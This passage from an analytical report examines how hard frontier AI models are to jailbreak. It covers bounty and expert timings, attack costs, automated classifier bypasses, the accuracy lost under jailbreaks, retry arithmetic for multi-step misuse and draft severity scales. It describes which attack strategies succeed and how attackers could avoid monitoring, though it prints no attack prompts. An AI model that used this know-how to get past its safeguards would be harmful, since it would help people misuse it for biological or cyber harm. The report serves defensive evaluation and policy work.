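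That record minimum is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the minimum tends to fall as the number of finds rises. Suppose every system were equally hard to break, with discovery times that followed an exponential distribution averaging 33 hours. The quickest of *n* finds would then take 33/*n* hours on average:

| Finds | Expected time of the quickest |
|---|---|
| 13 | 2.5 hours |
| 5 | 6.6 hours |
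| 2 | 16.5 hours |
| 1 | 33 hours |

A system in which testers found only one jailbreak would usually have the longest minimum time, even if it were no more secure than the others. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this measure depends heavily on how much testing a system received.

Self-reports can also be inaccurate. Participants may misremember how long they worked, or exaggerate it to tell a better story. Those who had taken part in an earlier campaign might leave out what they learned there. But rewards depended on the answers rather than the hours worked, so nobody had a direct financial reason to exaggerate.

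These times also come only from people who succeeded. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system, and the one successful attack took about 30 of them. An attacker can't know in advance whether he will succeed that quickly or, like many others, find nothing. The self-reported time shows how long a successful search can take, but the total is a better guide to how many hours a developer would have to pay for, or a criminal group would have to put in, before somebody succeeds.

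### AISI's experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has timed its own specialists, whose results should depend less on who signs up. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the second took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. The two times appear to be the ten minutes and seven hours that Davies gives in his talk.

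| Model tested by AISI | Subject | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model of the pair | Biological misuse | About 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biological misuse | About 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours, in each round of testing |

Part of the 40-fold increase comes from the low starting point. AISI broke the earlier model in ten minutes with an attack that was already public, so that figure excludes the time someone else spent inventing it. For the later model, the team apparently had to invent an attack itself. Attackers did face a real increase, because a copied prompt was no longer enough, but inventing a jailbreak didn't necessarily become 40 times harder.

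The increase also wasn't general, since the report says the required time is rising for "certain models and categories of harmful requests". Davies also found that a model's general capability was a poor guide to its resistance, accounting for only about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than those companies keep on their own servers. An attacker who lacks the skill to break one model may therefore be able to choose an easier one, provided it is capable enough for the task.

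The later results, The Decoder's report that GPT-5.5 was jailbroken in six hours and OpenAI's own account of GPT-5.6, show no further jump in the effort a jailbreak takes. They show that specialists can still break a developer's strong defenses within a working day. Both concern cyberattacks, so they can't show whether biological safeguards have continued to improve.

AISI's times are well below the averages of 27 and 33 hours from Anthropic's bounties. Greater skill may explain some of the difference. But AISI attacked different models on different subjects, and on GPT-5.6 it could read the monitor's reasoning, so these times don't establish that an AISI specialist is four or five times as fast as a good bounty hunter.

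### What an expert's choices are worth

FAR.AI's tests come closest to putting a number on expertise, because the expert and the software drew on the same techniques and faced the same models. Dividing the universal jailbreaks by the number of attacks gives:

| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert-guided attacks that were universal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | 12 |
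| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | – |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, someone choosing at random would need about 56 attempts on average to find a universal jailbreak, while someone with the expert's judgement would need about two. Random jailbreaks also tended to work in only one of the five domains, and many more of the expert's worked in three or more.

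The expert could probably have done better still by concentrating on the most promising strategies or tailoring the attacks to each model and domain.

All 500 expert attacks came from one person, so the ratios don't reflect how much experts differ. Random selection is also an odd stand-in for a beginner, because Timm and colleagues had already collected and adapted the techniques, so even the random attacks contained a lot of expertise. A real beginner might copy one well-known prompt, see it fail and give up.

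The bottom two rows limit what we can conclude from the ratios. Expertise multiplied the success rate on models that were already weak, but even a 26-fold multiplier doesn't raise a success rate of zero. Against the best-defended systems, the valuable skill may be learning from failures, which AISI's testers could do but FAR.AI's expert could not.

### What a search costs

FAR.AI reports that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, based on its spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. These averages imply total costs of roughly $3,700 and $5,000 for the two searches.

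An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would spend in each domain. In simplified form:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

A candidate is one combination of techniques. The attacker first tries it on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least half of them. Only a candidate that survives gets the full test of 103 requests, the number needed to distinguish reliably between a jailbreak that works 75% of the time and one that works 85% of the time. If a share *s* of candidates survives, the average number of attempts per candidate is

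8 + *s* × (103 − 8)

The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks resemble one another, because ten variations on one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated jailbreaks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attempt costs 10 cents, one candidate in ten passes the quick check, the attacker goes through 20 candidates and the redundancy factor is 1.5. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the search costs $52.50. Without the quick check, every candidate would get the full test and the search would cost $309.

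FAR.AI's estimates with the quick check are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

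Without the quick check, the estimates for the weaker models rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini, again leaving out biology. The check therefore lowers the estimates by a factor of about five to eleven, and it requires some basic statistics rather than a talent for persuading models. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

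The $14,200 figure is a lower bound that FAR.AI calculated for cases in which its search did not succeed. A larger unsuccessful search would have raised it, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol.

All these sums cover only the fees for using the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out wages and the cost of replacing suspended accounts. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without their tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but aren't actual prices.

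Skill seems to be worth most on the models where FAR.AI's fixed attacks found no universal jailbreak. On Grok 4.5, an hour of a good red-teamer's time might well cost more than the $58 that random search needs, so there would be little point in hiring one. On stronger models, the expert may be cheaper. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, but AISI's specialists found one in six hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that work would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the floor for GPT-5.5's successor.

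Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, though the hours are uncertain and the true figure could be anywhere from $13 to $29. The February 2025 prizes work out at about $15 an hour for the 339 people who passed a question. This is modest pay for skilled work, and most participants earned nothing. Some people who could have broken these systems may have had better-paid things to do, so low pay may partly explain why a bounty has few winners.

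### Whether the expertise is becoming cheap

There are signs that attackers can buy the expertise a jailbreak takes or get it from AI, which would make their own time and skill matter less.

Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty, in 2024, used other language models to help develop attacks. Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreak from any participant. Today's models are far more capable, so this result is poor evidence of how much language models can help attackers now.

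Criminals have also begun to package jailbreaks for others. Infosecurity Magazine reports research by Cato Networks, a security company, on a Russian-speaking cybercriminal who went from posting a jailbreak tutorial to selling a hacking tool with built-in Claude jailbreaks within three months. Buyers don't need to know how to write a jailbreak. If an attack takes 100 hours to develop and 50 people use it, that is two hours of development per user.

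Still, the article's only figure for how well the techniques work is the seller's own claim. Selling a jailbreak also exposes it, because a developer that obtains the tool can study the attack and block it. Packaging lets more people benefit from expertise, but the seller needs skill again to find a new attack whenever a developer blocks the old one.

Automation could replace that person too. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first fully automated attack to develop universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. This is the strongest evidence that human skill is replaceable, because those classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of human effort. Once built, such a program can take over the choice of wording.

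The attack triggers the classifiers a great many times while it searches, so a developer that looks for patterns across many exchanges could notice it and close the account before the search is finished. The paper recommends that kind of monitoring. A patient person who studies each refusal before trying again would attract less attention, so manual skill may still be useful to attackers who need to stay hidden. Specialists at a government institute wrote the program, and running something like it would take more programming than most bounty participants seem to have needed.

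An attacker who buys or automates a jailbreak still needs someone with the subject knowledge that contest graders provided to judge whether the answers are right. A second language model could help, but an attacker who already had an unguarded model good enough to check the answers would have much less need to jailbreak the first one.

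## What a successful jailbreak gives an attacker

A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may still give the attacker a poor answer, because disguising the request can make the model less accurate. A model that must decode a cipher, stay in character and reply in riddles tends to make more mistakes in the chemistry. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax". If the loss is large, a classifier gives some protection even when an attack succeeds, because it leads attackers to use disguises that ruin the answers.

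### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of four-choice, graduate-level science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Random guessing gets 25%, so the first jailbreak removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

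Four months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the tax shrinks as models improve. The researchers, who also work at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty or from government red-teamers, and 19 of them used ciphers. The test questions came from GPQA Diamond and from four biology benchmarks on hazardous-biology knowledge, laboratory protocols, DNA cloning and virology. All the questions were harmless and multiple-choice, so the researchers could check the answers against a key. They asked each question in ten ways, for instance by having the model reason first or criticise its own answer. They kept the best result for each jailbreak, since a serious attacker would tune the prompt too.

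When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost an average of 7.7%, or 7.1 points, but still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks and came within a few points of an unjailbroken Opus 4.5 on four. Someone who jailbreaks the newest model may therefore get better answers than someone with unrestricted use of an older one.

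These percentages understate the jailbreak tax, because a model that only guesses still gets some multiple-choice questions right. Opus 4's fall from 74.2% to 32.3% is a 56% loss of its raw score, but an 85% loss of its score above chance. Losses also vary widely around the average. Opus 4.6 lost between almost nothing and about 25%, depending on the benchmark.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues report two jailbreaks on one difficult benchmark, while Zhu and colleagues average over many jailbreaks, some of them simple, and over some questions that need little more than recall. The later paper also doesn't include Opus 4, an older model. The earlier figures are still good evidence that a particular jailbreak can severely reduce a particular model's performance, but they don't justify treating jailbreaks in general as less dangerous.

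### Why stronger models lose less

Much of the difference comes from how well the model decodes the request. Zhu and colleagues examined the GPQA transcripts of three models and found that decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. A model that misreads the question is unlikely to answer it correctly, however much biology it knows. Role-play and prompt injection leave the question readable, and representative jailbreaks of this kind reduced accuracy by only single-digit percentages for models from Sonnet 4 upwards.

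A model that has decoded the question may still reason less well under the jailbreak. To estimate how much reasoning each benchmark needs, the researchers compared the models' accuracy with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning added 25 points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 point on the hazardous-biology questions. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biology questions. The researchers call this pattern suggestive because they tested only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

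Long jailbreaks also reduce a model's performance more than short ones. The number of tokens that a jailbreak added to the prompt predicted the loss fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69. One possible explanation is that decoding, following elaborate instructions and solving the problem all draw on the same limited capacity, so small errors compound. The researchers didn't test this, but they cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, who found that models reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. If that explanation is right, a model that can reason in plain language before it writes a disguised answer should lose less, which may be partly why Opus 4.6 did so well with maximum thinking.

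The effect of jailbreaks on performance is less clear on long tasks, where the model acts as an agent. In a preliminary biology test, the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 fell by an average of 40% under a subset of the jailbreaks, far more than on the multiple-choice questions. But OpenAI found almost no loss on hacking tasks when it tested its strongest automated jailbreak on GPT-5.6 with blocking turned off. The two tests used different models, subjects and attacks, so they show only that long tasks sometimes, but not always, make the loss much larger.

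### The attacks that get through

An average over 28 jailbreaks includes many that no longer work, and a low tax on an attack that the classifier blocks is of no use to anyone. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran the jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that Anthropic protects with Constitutional Classifiers, and set the share of exchanges that escaped blocking against the loss of accuracy:

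| Attack | Exchanges not blocked | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking (automated) | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Best prompt injection (from red-teamers) | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most other jailbreaks | Near zero | Varies widely |

The ciphers in the third row fit the hopeful view of the tax, since they often escape the classifier but badly damage the answer. Boundary Point Jailbreaking avoids this trade-off. It puts machine-discovered text before the question and leaves the question unchanged, so the researchers suspect that the model ignores the added text. The prefixes that lowered the classifier's score most did not reduce accuracy any more than the others did.

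For human-developed jailbreaks, the second row matters most, because expert red-teamers wrote that injection without an automated search and it preserved most of the model's ability. The 84% figure represents 21 of 25 prompts, so the true share could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. An exchange also counts as "not blocked" if the classifier lets it pass because the assistant refused or gave a useless reply. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how often the injection would have produced a harmful answer, and the real rate could be much lower.

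Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop assuming jailbreaks meaningfully reduce a model's capability when they argue that the model is safe to release. The evidence supports this, because a single attack that causes almost no loss defeats the assumption. It doesn't show that every jailbreak now causes so little loss. They studied only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless multiple-choice questions carry over to harmful requests. But picking the right protocol from a list is easier than writing one out, and a long answer in code gives a model many more chances to make mistakes.

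### What happens over ten steps

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter to an attacker who needs many answers in a row. In Sharma and colleagues' simple model, an attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step gets all ten only about 0.6% of the time. This looks reassuring, but it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard and that the attacker tries each only once. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

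| Version of the model | Chance of a complete set of ten |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% |
| Five steps at 90%, five at 30% | 0.14% |
| Half of all jailbreaks work at 90% on every step, half at 30% | 17% |
| Up to two tries per step | 17% |
| Up to three tries per step | 52% |
| Unlimited tries, but half of all failures get the account closed | 6% |

The defender benefits when some steps are harder than others. The average chance per step in the second row is still 60%, but for a given average, the attacker's chance of completing every step is highest when all the steps are equally difficult. Real questions do vary a lot in difficulty, as the first bounty showed. However, an attacker might not need the model for the easy steps. If a textbook covers seven of the ten steps, the chance of getting the other three from the model at 60% each is about 22%.

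The third row applies the same two percentages to the jailbreak as a whole instead of to each step. An attacker with a good jailbreak is likely to do well on every question, so successes tend to occur together. In the extreme case, a jailbreak has a 60% chance of working on every question and otherwise works on none, so the chance of a complete set is also 60%. For real attacks, the chance is probably between 60% and the figure for independent steps.

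Retries make the largest difference. With three tries per step, the chance of success on each step rises from 60% to 93.6%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises to slightly more than half. An attacker with unlimited tries would need about 17 attempts on average to complete all ten. Developers can counter this by watching for repeated failures and closing accounts. The last row shows how much this can reduce the attacker's chances, but the effect depends on catching the attacker quickly. If only one failure in ten leads to a closed account, the chance of a complete set goes back up to 52%.

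The attacker also has to know when to retry. A refusal is obvious, but a detailed answer with a mistake looks like a success, and the 60% in the original model counts detailed answers whether or not they are correct. The jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose a model without a jailbreak gets each step right 95% of the time, which gives it a 60% chance of getting all ten steps right. Reducing the per-step accuracy by 7.7%, the average loss for Opus 4.6, lowers that chance to 27%. Haiku 4.5's loss of 33.1% lowers it to about 1%, while Opus 4.6's loss of 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowers it to 49%.

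A jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) that is barely noticeable on one question can more than halve a novice's chances of success over ten. An expert would catch many of the errors and lose much less. The tax is worth continuing to measure, but it is a poor safeguard to depend on because it protects least against the best attacks and the most knowledgeable attackers.

### A draft scale for severity

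A government or company can't tell from success rates and benchmark scores how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the scale Anthropic and its partners began drafting after the Fable 5 shutdown was meant to rate a jailbreak by its outcome and impact, not merely by whether it was possible. The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, published in November 2026, has a similar aim, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks and so offers no rating for the biological and chemical questions in most of the bounties.

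Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. Assessors give a jailbreak 0 to 3 points on each of four dimensions:

| Dimension | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools can do | About what the model could do without safeguards |
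| Capability scope | One specific action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes very heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The points add up to a rating from low to critical, but the score for capability gain limits how low or high that rating can be. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new can't be rated high just because it is easy to find and use. The Forum still wants developers to deal with jailbreaks that score zero for capability gain, using ordinary usage policies and standard security ratings.

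The top score for capability gain nearly requires a low jailbreak tax, since a jailbreak that ruins the model's work can't match the model without safeguards. Anthropic's own draft of July 2026 deals with quality more directly, by lowering the capability gain score if a technique produces many outputs and only an expert could tell which ones work. In that case the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. The draft also separates knowledge of hacking from skill with language models. A jailbreak that greatly speeds up professional hackers but takes a specialist in language models to operate would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization, Anthropic's counterpart to ease of deployment.

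Both drafts compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used across the internet that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would score zero.

This makes sense for measuring what one attacker gains, but the alternatives in the Forum's draft include other language models with weaker safeguards. If one company releases a capable model that is easy to break, jailbreaks of every other company's models may be rated less severe, although nobody has fixed them. Such a scale can help a developer decide what to repair first, but it is less suited to judging whether the public is getting safer.

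### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June 2026 shows how much depends on capability gain. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a score on the Forum's scale, so the numbers below are only illustrations, inferred from the positions that each took at the time:

| Dimension | Anthropic's view | The government's view | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
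| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | Other models reproduced the findings; the underlying model can do much more |
| Capability scope | 1 | 2 | Several vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an exploit |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | The request resembled routine code repair, but using the result takes some skill |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 | Amazon found it within days, but the technique wasn't public |
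| Sum | 5, limited by the zero | 9 | |

The two sides could agree on the scores in the bottom half of the table. If anything, Anthropic's defense would raise them, because a technique is easier to discover and use when the request is more ordinary. AI Frontiers also calls the bypass narrow, although with the word "alleged". Even an alarmed official would have had trouble justifying a 3 for scope, because finding a flaw and showing how to exploit it are closely related tasks.

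The score for capability gain decides the outcome. Anthropic gave it a zero based on what the demonstration produced, while the government gave it a 3 based on what the underlying model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. The 3 would have been right if the technique had worked equally well on difficult code, because the attacker would then have had something close to Mythos 5.

Under Anthropic's July draft, a finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated "Informational" whatever its other scores. Anthropic drafted that rule within weeks of a dispute in which its main argument was that other models could do the same thing. The rule is reasonable, and the Forum has adopted a very similar one, but it also clears the company that proposed it. Tom's Hardware calls the two drafts "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but has not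 confirmed that the company helped write the Forum's newer draft.

According to Kumari, the Forum describes Version 1.0 as an initial release, plans to test it on different jailbreaks, and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Those comments could address who should do the scoring, and whether assessors should score the output that a tester happened to obtain or the most that the technique could obtain. In June, each side would have filled in the table itself and stood by its own score. The government process that CNAS (2026) proposes would also include monthly meetings with developers to track the balance between attack and defense, which could give officials a better idea of what competing models can do before the next report arrives.
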